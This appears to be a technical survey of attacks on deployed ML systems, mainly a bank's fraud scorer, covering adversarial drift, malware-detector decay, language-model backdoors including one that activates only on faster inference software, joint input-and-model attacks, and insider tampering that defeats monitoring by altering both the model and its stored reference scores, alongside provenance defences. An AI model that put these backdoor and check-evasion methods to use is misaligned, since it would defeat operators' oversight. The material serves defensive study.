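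For example, suppose half of the imaginary attackers would split a €900 payment into three. Before the ring acts, the operator can expect 20 + 0.5 × 300 = 170 frauds among the day's €300 payments, or about 0.8%, compared with 0.1% based on past data alone. The estimate is only as good as the operator's list of possible attacks, since any attack missing from it gets a probability of zero.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a game in which the people being classified are not necessarily enemies. In their example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it selects applicants by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

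In this game a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant can then change the true record x to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know. Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f by 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability of judging the *original* record correctly.

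Suppose the school wants to accept homes with at least 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.02. Families will buy up to 99 books to get in. If the school requires 149 books, a family with 50 buys 99 more, at a cost of 1.98. A family with 49 would need 100 more, at a cost of 2, so it doesn't buy any. The school makes no mistakes, but many qualified families have to buy books they don't want.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for costs of the form

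c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

which includes the books. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a rough model of what each change would cost a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the cost model was wrong. They consider secrecy a weak alternative, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the decisions themselves.

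Making the rule stricter works less well for payment fraud. Applicants know about the school's rule and can act on it, but honest cardholders don't change their spending to pass a fraud check, so a stricter rule for €300 payments would block more of their payments. The ring's costs are also uncertain, because the price of stolen cards changes and the bank can't observe it directly.

### When repeated retraining settles

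In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the operator keeps retraining without planning ahead. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, but their results don't require a known cost function.

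They use a distribution map, D(θ), to describe the data that appear when an operator deploys a model with weights θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a record z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

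A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data: if the weights move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. The distance the data move is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that records must travel to turn one distribution into the other. γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its best point, and β is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights or data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

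A scorer with a single weight shows how this works. Let θ be the typical size of a fraud, and let the scorer give its highest scores to payments near θ. With a loss of ½(z − θ)², retraining sets θ to the average fraud, and γ and β are both 1. Suppose fraudsters respond by making every fraud 600 − 0.5θ euros, so ε is 0.5. Starting from €500, retraining gives

€350, €425, €387.50, €406.25, …

and settles at €400. Now suppose they respond twice as strongly, with frauds of 800 − θ euros. Then ε is 1, which is just too high, and retraining gives

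€300, €500, €300, €500, …

for ever. A stable model exists at €400 in this case too, but retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either 1 or −1, and the probability of the outcome is ½ + μX + εθX, so predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.12 and ε is 0.2, these values are 0.15 and 0.20. The model with the larger θ does better because it makes outcomes easier to predict. Retraining doesn't account for this effect because it treats the data as given. When the loss curves strongly enough and both the loss and the data change smoothly, stable and best models are close together.

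Attackers can break nearly all of these assumptions. For example, the framework assumes that a model always produces the same data, whenever the operator deploys it. But if a bank goes back to its January model, a fraud ring that has since learned to split its payments can still do so, and the data may differ from January's.

The limit on sensitivity also fails easily. Leaving card costs aside, the ring will split every payment if the scorer catches 50.1% of €900 frauds and 49.9% of €300 frauds, and none if the figures are reversed. A tiny change in the model then moves all of the ring's frauds, so no finite ε bounds the shift. Many small fraudsters with different costs would switch at different points, so their combined response would be smoother.

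Decision trees and deep networks also don't satisfy the theorem's curvature condition on the loss function. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) stresses that ordinary convexity is not enough. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee disappears if any of the conditions fails. Retraining may still converge, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem also assumes correct labels, which attackers can delay or falsify.

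Most work on strategic classification assumes that people respond to a new model instantly. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) considers the case where they take time to adapt. The interaction can then reach either of two equilibria, depending on whether the decision-maker anticipates the response or reacts to it. In some settings, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the decision-maker reacts. A bank and a fraud ring are unlikely to prefer the same equilibrium, because what one gains is mostly what the other loses.

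Even if retraining settles, the resulting model may be useless. Once fraudsters copy honest payments perfectly, each new model will be the same as the last because there is nothing left to learn. This is stable in the theory's sense, but the bank would still be losing money.

### A traffic jam made with 99 phones

Attackers can cause these shifts without using machine learning. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin and made Google Maps show a traffic jam on an empty street. Maps estimates traffic from its users' phones, and many slow phones on one road normally mean slow cars. This was a concept shift because the slow phones no longer indicated slow cars.

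The idea came from a May Day demonstration where Maps showed a huge jam although there were hardly any cars nearby, according to an interview with Android Authority. Weckert then spent more than a year gathering phones, most of them borrowed. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street, because Maps did not register it when it stopped.

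When a vehicle using Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map. A plain average can't explain this, because 99 phones moving at 5 km/h and one car at 50 km/h average only 5.45 km/h. Google presumably gave extra weight to fast vehicles or had some other way to recognise them. Its spokesperson told 9to5Google that Maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but did not yet fully handle travel by wagon.

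Perdomo and colleagues include traffic forecasts among their examples of performative predictions. *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020) explains that Maps sends drivers around a jam. The false jam could therefore have prevented its own correction by diverting the drivers whose phones would have shown that the street was clear.

### How malware detectors lose accuracy

Malware provides much better evidence of drift than payment fraud, because researchers can collect dated files going back years. Malware developers can also test detectors with little effort. *Needles in a haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) found developers testing their own malware in public sandboxes, which are services that run a suspicious program in isolation and record what it does. According to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), developers often upload early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal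 and revise them until nothing detects them.

These tests also let defenders see malware early. Malware from well-known targeted attacks, including the spying tool Regin, had reached Graziano and colleagues' sandbox months or years before anyone detected it in use. They built a method that automatically identified such uploads with good accuracy.

Researchers measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated by training it on files from before a certain date and testing it on later ones, which is called time-ordered evaluation. A random split would let the detector train on files from the same period as the test files, which a deployed detector can't do. Saul and colleagues mention a study that used the same collection of Windows files as they did and reported an F1 score of 99% with a split that ignored dates. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms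 that are correct.

Saul and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on files from September 2019 and earlier, using static features, which describe a file without running it. They then tested the model on files from each of the next 12 months, and its F1 fell from 97.5% to 91%.

| Month | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Malware from new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 3.4% |
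| March 2020 | 4.2% | 24.4% | 3.6% |
| July 2020 | 11.1% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 15.1% |

New families of malware explain only a small part of the decline. With the columns combined, the detector missed about 5.2% of all malware in October 2019 and 17.1% in September 2020. About four-fifths of that increase came from new versions of families that it had trained on.

The amount of drift depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. Alam and colleagues used the same collection and found almost none. They trained an XGBoost model, also made of decision trees, on files from the last three months of 2019, and it averaged an F1 of 99.2% on files from April to September 2020. The studies used different training periods and files, and Saul and colleagues set a stricter limit on false alarms. A strict limit can make a detector look worse as it ages, because malware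 that used to score just above the threshold falls below it.

The dates can also be wrong. Kalný and colleagues dated samples by their file headers, which malware authors can fake, and excluded about 10% of samples because the header date conflicted with the date VirusTotal first received the file.

A more basic limitation is that the malware in these collections was written to evade the detectors of its own time, by people who had never encountered the model being tested. Time-ordered evaluation therefore measures how accurate a detector remains when attackers are adapting to other products, and a detector in wide use could lose accuracy faster.

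### What retraining recovers

Alam and colleagues measured how much of the lost accuracy retraining can restore with either true labels or pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels are labels that a model assigns to new files when it is confident. Their method, ADAPT, retrains the model every month on the original labelled files and the newly pseudo-labelled ones. The table gives F1 for XGBoost on two collections of Android apps.

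| Collection | No retraining | Pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, 2020–2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| APIGraph features, 2013–2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |

Pseudo-labels recovered about half as much as true labels did on the first collection and about a third as much on the second. Even with true labels, the retrained model missed 41% of the malware in the first collection.

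A few well-chosen expert labels can improve a model a lot. In a separate experiment with different tuning, experts labelled 50 apps a month. XGBoost's F1 on the first collection was 62.5% when Alam and colleagues chose those apps at random, and 81.3% when they chose the apps the model was least certain about. Adding pseudo-labels raised the second figure only to 81.7%. But Saul and colleagues cite an earlier study of Windows malware in which choosing at random worked about as well as careful selection.

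In Saul and colleagues' own test, monthly retraining with expert labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files cut the share of malware missed from 6.4% to 4.2%, averaged over the year. Their system, Trident, missed 3.6% without new labels. It combines the original detector with rules that a language model wrote from reports of what malware did in a sandbox. Malware authors can easily change how a file looks, but finding a new way to hide files or survive a restart takes more work.

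The language model may have seen some of the test malware during training, so Saul and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with malware from 2026. The rules alone caught 93.9% of it, about the same as before. But nobody in either test was trying to evade the rules. Most of the malware the rules missed had left sparse sandbox reports, and malware authors already know how to write programs that detect a sandbox and do nothing suspicious inside it.

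Operators can also save effort by retraining only when a statistical detector signals drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with regular retraining and no retraining in 400 experiments. Retraining on a signal was nearly as accurate as regular retraining and required fewer new models. Kalný and colleagues cite a similar 2025 study that trained about 40% fewer models and stayed within 0.5% of the accuracy of regular retraining. The savings depend on drift being detected, which an attacker may try to prevent.

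If a model automatically labels a file wrongly and then trains on that label, it becomes more confident in the mistake, a process researchers call self-poisoning. Self-poisoning caused a sudden collapse in the performance of DroidEvolver, an earlier system that relied on these automatic labels (pseudo-labels), when other researchers tested it with a realistic mix of apps.

ADAPT reduces the risk by requiring much more confidence to label an app "harmless" than to label it "malicious". On the APIGraph collection, the starting threshold was 96% to 98% for harmless apps and 63% to 70% for malware. Alam and colleagues reason that developers of harmless apps have no motive to disguise them, while evasive malware may look harmless. The tradeoff was that the share of harmless apps XGBoost wrongly flagged on that collection rose from 0.97% to 2.26%.

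The ADAPT paper doesn't test the method against deliberate poisoning. If an attacker's malware passes the higher threshold for a benign label, it evades the current detector and also enters the next detector's training data with that false label.

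## Attacks that change the model and the data together

In a 2023 talk, Kegelmeyer distinguished attacks that "subvert" the training data or the model from attacks that "evade" a working model by changing its inputs. A backdoor attack does both. The altered model passes tests on ordinary data, and an input with the trigger causes no failure in a sound model, so the failure occurs only when the altered model receives such an input.

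Suppose 500 of the day's 1,000,000 payments carry a trigger. Even if the backdoor turns every one of those decisions from right to wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most

500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05 percentage points.

The miss rate is much more sensitive than accuracy. If 500 of the day's 1,000 frauds contain the trigger, a sound scorer would miss 100 of those 500, while the backdoored one misses them all. Total misses rise from 200 to 600, which raises the true miss rate from 20% to 60% but lowers accuracy by only 0.04 points. The operator can detect this only by testing on recent frauds with correct labels, because older frauds contain no triggers.

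Guessing at the trigger may not help either. When Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor with phrases that looked similar to the trigger, the models still answered normally.

### A backdoor that stays off during testing

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a third condition, the software that runs the model. Operators often run language models on software that saves time by rearranging or simplifying the arithmetic, which changes the results very slightly. Wang and colleagues altered models to amplify those differences so that the trigger works only on the faster software.

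In one experiment, researchers tested the original and altered weights, each with and without the trigger. Only the altered weights with the trigger produced the attacker's answer, 63.7% of the time on the faster software and never on the ordinary software. A tester who had both the altered weights and the trigger would have found nothing on the ordinary software, so operators should test a model on the same software that will serve it.

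### Optimising the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied how much an attacker gains by planning both changes at once. Their attacker supplies the model, later chooses the input, and wants a particular image to get a particular wrong answer. A large change to the image is easy to see, and a large change to the model causes errors on other images. The attacker therefore looks for an image x and weights θ that minimise

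ℓ(x; θ) + λℓ_f(x) + νℓ_s(θ).

Here ℓ measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer, ℓ_f measures how much the image has changed, and ℓ_s is the share of other images whose classification changes. The weights λ and ν set how much the attacker prioritizes hiding each change. Solving for x and θ at once is hard, so the method improves the image while holding the model fixed, then retrains the model while holding the image fixed, and repeats. It usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds.

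On photographs of skin lesions, changing only the image made the model about 25% confident in the wrong diagnosis, and changing only the model made it about 40% confident. Changing both, within the same limits, raised that confidence above 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the joint attack, because it can change both the image and the model up to their limits, while each of the other attacks can change only one.

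A small change to the image also made the change to the model much less noticeable. When the attacker altered traffic-sign images by only 5% of the amount an image-only attack requires, the altered model made about 48% fewer errors on other images than it did in a model-only attack.

Pang and colleagues explain this with geometry. An image gets the wrong answer when it lies on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes. The attacker can move the image across the boundary or push out a bulge in the boundary until it covers the image, but every other image inside the bulge then gets the wrong answer too. If the image moves a fraction z of the way, the bulge needs only 1 − z of its former height. For a shallow bulge in d dimensions, the volume shrinks to roughly

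(1 − z)^((d + 1)/2)

of what it was. With z = 0.1 and d = 50, that is 0.9^25.5, or about 7%. Moving the image a tenth of the way would avoid 93% of the errors on other images. Real images have thousands of dimensions, for which the formula predicts much larger savings than the experiments found, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Defences that examine only one side

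An attacker who can change the input more and the model less, or the reverse, can influence which type of detector is more likely to catch the attack. When Pang and colleagues changed the image more and the model less in tests on ImageNet photographs, a detector of unusual inputs caught 53% of the attacks instead of 17%, while a detector of unusual models caught 44% instead of 63%. On a set of smaller images, each detector caught only 29% of the attacks at one intermediate setting.

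Adversarial training, which retrains a model on deliberately altered inputs, is a standard defence against input-only attacks. After retraining on the skin images, those attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time. The joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even though its limit on image changes was 30 times smaller.

Pang and colleagues also built a detector that combined evidence from the model and its inputs. It reconstructed a likely trigger from the model, then checked whether incoming images behaved as if they contained a trigger. This raised the F1 score by less than 0.2 compared with checking the inputs alone. They had tuned the attack against the two original detectors but not the combined one, so an attacker who knew about the combined detector might reduce that gain.

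*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later gave better evidence that coordination itself matters. It adapted the method to models that control simulated robots. The attacker alters a finished model and later adds a trigger to the robot's observations. The attack succeeded 71.9% of the time on average when it alternated between improving the trigger and changing the model, but 50.7% of the time when it finished the trigger first, using the same number of trigger-learning steps. Both versions changed the model and the input, and both left ordinary performance at about 91% of the clean model's, so the gain came from fitting the two changes to each other.

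The technique remains in use. *DSBA* (2026) alternates between training an image encoder and training a generator that makes a different trigger for each image. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) optimises a trigger together with a component that generates prompts for a model.

In 2023, Kegelmeyer advised customers to demand the training data and full access to any model they buy, and then inspect it, but added "Good luck; tools are scarce". There are more tools now. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, has chapters on detecting them by analysing weights and by reconstructing triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for internal mechanisms shared by backdoors from poisoned training and those from direct weight editing.

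An operator can also try to repair the model without finding the trigger. Further training on trusted data was the most effective defence Dai and colleagues tested, and it cut the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack from 85% to 0.6% on average. This defence requires access to the weights and clean data. It may fail if the supplier built the network to resist further training, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved is possible.

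### How a tampered model shapes its successor

An attacker who alters a fraud scorer can corrupt its future training data without editing any records, because the scorer's alerts determine which payments investigators examine.

Suppose a merchant handles 10,000 payments a day, including 100 small frauds, and cardholders dispute only 10% of frauds this small. Before any tampering, the fraud model flags 80 of the 100. Investigators confirm those 80 and cardholders dispute 2 of the other 20, so 82 are labelled as fraud. An insider then alters the model to pass every payment at this merchant. Investigators no longer examine any of the merchant's payments, cardholders dispute 10 of the 100 frauds, and the other 90 enter the training data as genuine. The merchant's recorded fraud rate falls from 0.82% to 0.1%, the same as the true rate for payments in general.

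The next model learns to treat the merchant as ordinary, even though its training code is correct and nobody has edited a label. Unless the frauds are detected some other way, that model also raises few alerts for the merchant, so the labels used to train its successor have the same fault. Deleting the tampered file and dismissing the insider will not alone stop this cycle.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a similar loop that needs no attacker. Software sends police to an area, the crimes they discover there update the software, and it keeps sending them back regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but cannot remove it entirely. Disputes have a similar effect on the fraud scorer. If cardholders disputed 70% of the small frauds, the merchant's recorded rate would be at least 0.7%, and the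 next model would probably start flagging the merchant's payments again.

More data of the same kind may not correct the error. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Each claim had two features, both with a true weight of 1, and the insurer's initial estimates were 2 and 1. It always chose claims with both features at their maximum, so it could learn only the sum of the weights. The estimated sum moved towards its true value of 2, but the difference between the estimates stayed at 1, so they approached 1.5 and 0.5. When the insurer instead chose claims partly at random, favouring suspicious ones, its estimates approached the true weights. If an attacker sets the starting model, some of its errors could likewise remain however often the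 model is updated with accurate data.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a more general limit on what operators can learn about automatically approved payments whose labels have not arrived. Without some assumption about how fraud changes over time, the available data are equally compatible with none or all of those payments being fraudulent. Past labels help only if the operator can justify applying them to current payments, and a tampered model undermines that justification. Random audits can supply some of the missing labels.

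A new model can score well by reproducing the decisions of the model it replaces if those decisions are used as test labels. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, includes a task in which the agent must find couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained models on an earlier risk engine's history, labeling a courier a thief if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. On later data, the model it chose ranked a courier labeled a thief above one who wasn't 93.2% of the time, but those labels came from the same history. The prompt had recommended the labels, and the agent noted that they were proxies. If an attacker had tampered with the old engine, the new model could have earned the same high score by learning to repeat the effects of the tampering.

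### When the stored reference changes too

Many checks compare a model with data the operator stored earlier. For example, a bank might keep 1,000 reference payments and the scores the approved model gave them. Each night it runs the current model on those payments and counts how many scores differ from the stored ones.

Suppose an insider changes the model's scores for one merchant, which accounts for 50 of the reference payments. The check finds 50 mismatches. If the insider edits only the 50 stored scores, it again finds 50 mismatches. But if the insider installs an altered model f′ and also replaces every stored score with

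sᵢ′ = f′(xᵢ),

it finds none. Each change would raise an alarm alone, but together they raise none. Storing a million reference payments instead of 1,000 would not help, because the insider can recalculate all the scores automatically.

The same method defeats a file hash if the insider can replace the stored hash, and a two-sample test if the insider can add the new kind of payment to the stored sample. Some banks' systems might recalculate their reference scores whenever the model file changes, in which case the insider only has to change the file. The person or program that can replace the model should therefore not be able to edit the reference. An attacker who adds a backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't need to edit the reference, since the reference payments probably don't contain the trigger.

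Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, use a set of stored, labelled records as examples each time they make a prediction. An attacker can therefore change the predictions by changing the records, while the model's weights and their hash stay the same. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends treating these records as security-sensitive and checking their provenance and labels.

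### Which checks can detect which attacks

The table assumes that validation uses everyday labels collected before deployment. The file hash compares the running model's file with a fingerprint taken right after training. The input check compares live payments with older ones, and the output check compares live scores with those from a copy of the model saved after training. The trusted holdout tests the running model. If a supplier alters the model before the bank takes the fingerprint and saves the copy, neither the file hash nor the output check can detect the change.

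| Attack | What changes | Validation score | File hash | Input check | Output check | Trusted holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered label flips | Data | Yes | No | No | No | Shows the true accuracy |
| Labels flipped in whole clusters | Data | No | No | No | No | If it covers those clusters |
| Backdoor from poisoned records | Data | No | No | If the trigger is unusual | No | If it contains the trigger |
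| Adversarial drift | Data | No | No | If the shift is large | No | If it is recent |
| Edited weights, no trigger | Model | No | Yes | No | On affected payments | On affected payments |
| Model substitution by a host | Model | No | No, if the host shows the right file | No | Unless the host recognises the test | If errors rise enough |
| Edited weights and a trigger | Both | No | Yes | If the trigger is unusual | On payments with the trigger | If it contains the trigger |
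| Tampered model that distorts later labels | Both | No | Only the first model | No | Only the first model | If it includes low-scoring frauds |
| Altered model and altered references | Both | No | No | No | No | On affected payments |

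## Provenance records: what they prove and what they leave open

An insider who replaces both the model and the stored reference scores can pass every comparison the bank makes. Cryptographic provenance records make this harder, because the insider would also need signatures that only other people or machines can produce.

### From a hash to a chain

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, such as the 64 characters produced by the common SHA-256. Changing one label in a training file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the bank hashes the model file after training and again before loading it, matching hashes mean the file hasn't changed. But an insider who can overwrite the stored hash can still replace the file without the check detecting it.

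A digital signature reveals when an insider has replaced both a file and its hash. The training service signs the original hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The insider can't sign the new hash, so the check fails.

A bare signature shows who vouched for a file but not how the file came about. For that, the training service signs a statement about the step it carried out, called an attestation. Write H(D) for the hash of the nightly snapshot of labelled payments, H(C) for the hash of the training code and H(W) for the hash of the model's weights. Four attestations make a simple chain for the fraud scorer:

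1. Database: tonight's snapshot has hash H(D).
2. Training service: code H(C) ran on data H(D) and produced weights H(W).
3. Validation team: model H(W) passed its tests.
4. Server: the live model came from a file with hash H(W).

A verifier checks the provenance chain by confirming that every signature is valid, that each signer was authorized for the step they signed, and that each step's input hash matches the output hash of an earlier step.

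| What the insider does | Where a check fails |
|---|---|
| Edits labels after the database signs the snapshot | Training: the data don't match H(D) |
| Swaps the model file after training | Validation: the file doesn't match H(W) |
| Swaps the model file after validation | Loading: the file doesn't match H(W) |
| Alters the weights in the server's memory | Nowhere, unless special hardware protects the memory |
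| Enters false verdicts before the snapshot | Nowhere |

These checks work only if the training service and the server stop after a mismatch. The same method protects the reference scores if someone other than the model's owner signs them, because an insider would then need two people's keys to replace both the model and the scores.

### Signing model files

A model usually consists of several files, including its weights, settings and, for a language model, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers them all with one signature. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), the signer lists every file with its hash, then signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. If an attacker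 swaps the tokenizer but leaves the weights alone, the signature check still fails.

OMS accepts keys from a company's own certificate system, self-signed certificates and bare keys. With a self-signed certificate or a bare key, users need another channel to learn which key to expect, because an attacker can just as easily sign a tampered model with a new key.

Signing keys that last for years are also worth stealing. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes how the project lets a training job sign a model without keeping such a key. The job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, and users can check the signature against the log even after the certificate expires. The log is meant to stop a rogue insider from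 releasing a model in the company's name, but it only exposes such a release, so somebody at the company has to watch for unauthorised entries.

Some large publishers have adopted model signing, although the tools are not yet settled. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to build OMS into NGC and Google's Kaggle. In May 2026, the newest release of Sigstore's signing tool on a mirror run by the physics laboratory CERN, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha".

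Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the details they hoped to add to the format later. A bank that downloads a signed model can confirm who published it, but the signature may not cover any information about its training data.

### Build levels and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much trust a record of a software build deserves. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

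| Level | Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

If the bank treats training as a build under SLSA, a level 1 record offers little protection because the insider could rewrite it. Level 2 would expose a model file swapped after training. Level 3 also makes it harder for an engineer to interfere with the training job while it runs. Version 1.2 of the standard brought back a separate track for source code. Neither the build track nor the source track covers whether the payments in the snapshot are labelled correctly.

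A bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that software formats don't capture the full complexity of AI systems. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the formats' limited use to low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping the bills up to date, and cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents knew what a software bill of materials was.

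Completeness is also a poor measure of whether an AI bill of materials is accurate. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated bills for models on Hugging Face from their public repositories, including the descriptions and licences that uploaders provide, and then checked that each bill had the expected structure. A malicious uploader could get an excellent score by filling in every field with false information.

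In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. The draft, which is a proposal and not a standard, would use a chain of signed statements to link the training data to each answer the model gives. According to Sharif, no production system yet signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

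### What governments recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance titled *AI Data Security*. It recommends storing data in a signed, append-only database, where whoever makes a change signs it and adds it as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the database.

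For the fraud scorer, this would mean investigators sign every verdict as they enter it. The bank could then tell who entered a label and when, which statistical tests for clustered label errors don't show. It would still have to store the evidence for each verdict separately.

Some of the advice is weaker. NSA suggests that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no *known* compromised data. An honest supplier can certify this and still sell a model with an undiscovered backdoor. NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. That may dilute a broad bias, but the results of Souly and colleagues suggest it does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

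### Hash lists for web datasets

Hashes defend against attackers who buy expired domains to replace the images in a web dataset. The maintainer publishes a hash with each image's address, and users discard any download that doesn't match.

A hash can show that an image has changed, but not whether the change was malicious. If a website compresses its pictures or adds a logo, their hashes change, and every user who checks them discards the pictures. Suppose a list has 400 million images, of which an attacker has replaced 0.01% (40,000) and websites have harmlessly altered 5% (20 million). The check removes all 40,000 bad images, but also 500 good ones for every bad one. The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure will grow as the list ages. Maintainers can reduce the loss by periodically downloading the images again and reviewing the changes, as NSA recommends, but this takes a lot of work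 for a large dataset.

A hash list can show that an image matches what was on the page when the maintainer compiled the list. If an attacker had already poisoned the image by then, the poisoned version will pass the check.

Text gathered by crawling the web has no original version to hash. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources, for instance by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites. An attacker then has to poison many sites, but the rule would also exclude legitimate material that appears only once.

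The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a photograph, video or recording. They can record where a file came from and how it was edited, so a cropped photograph can keep a valid history even though its hash no longer matches the original's. Credentials don't establish that a picture is truthful, as the NSA notes in its guidance. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene. A missing credential isn't evidence of forgery either, since many genuine pictures have none.

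### Proving which data trained a model

An attestation from a training service is only as trustworthy as the service. A customer who doesn't trust the supplier might want evidence that the stated data produced the delivered weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a supplier to give evidence of which data a model was trained on. The supplier hands over a transcript of the training run, with the data, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way. A verifier can repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the next saved copy. Models also temporarily fit recently seen examples better than others, so if a saved copy shows no such effect for examples the supplier claims to have just used, the claim is doubtful. The supplier has to commit to the run's random seed in advance, which limits its ability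 to pick convenient random numbers. The verifier must see the data, and a few poisoned records could still be hard to notice in a very large transcript.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince the verifier without revealing the data. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights but hides them. It then writes each training step as a large set of equations and proves that the committed numbers satisfy them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this for a method that trains only a small set of extra weights. Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove in its smaller setting. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would need

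10,000 × 16.8 = 168,000 seconds,

or nearly two days of proving, while the proof for a full run took a laptop about 0.2 seconds to check. In a survey of such systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that another one needed 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is roughly 1,000 times as long as the training step itself.

A proof takes less computation if it leaves out the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the model trained, and proving the main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 131 seconds. But a backdoored model can reach the same score if none of the auditor's inputs contains the trigger.

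Even a complete proof of training can't detect poisoning, because a poisoned dataset and an honest training run together give a perfectly valid proof.

### Proving which model answered

A host can show the bank a correctly signed file and still run a different one. Statistical audits check the answers for signs of a swap, while trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs provide evidence about the computation itself.

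Trusted hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. The chip hashes what it loads and signs the result with a key that traces to the manufacturer. The customer compares that hash with the one for the approved model, so someone has to publish hashes for the weights and the software that runs them, ideally with source code that others can inspect.

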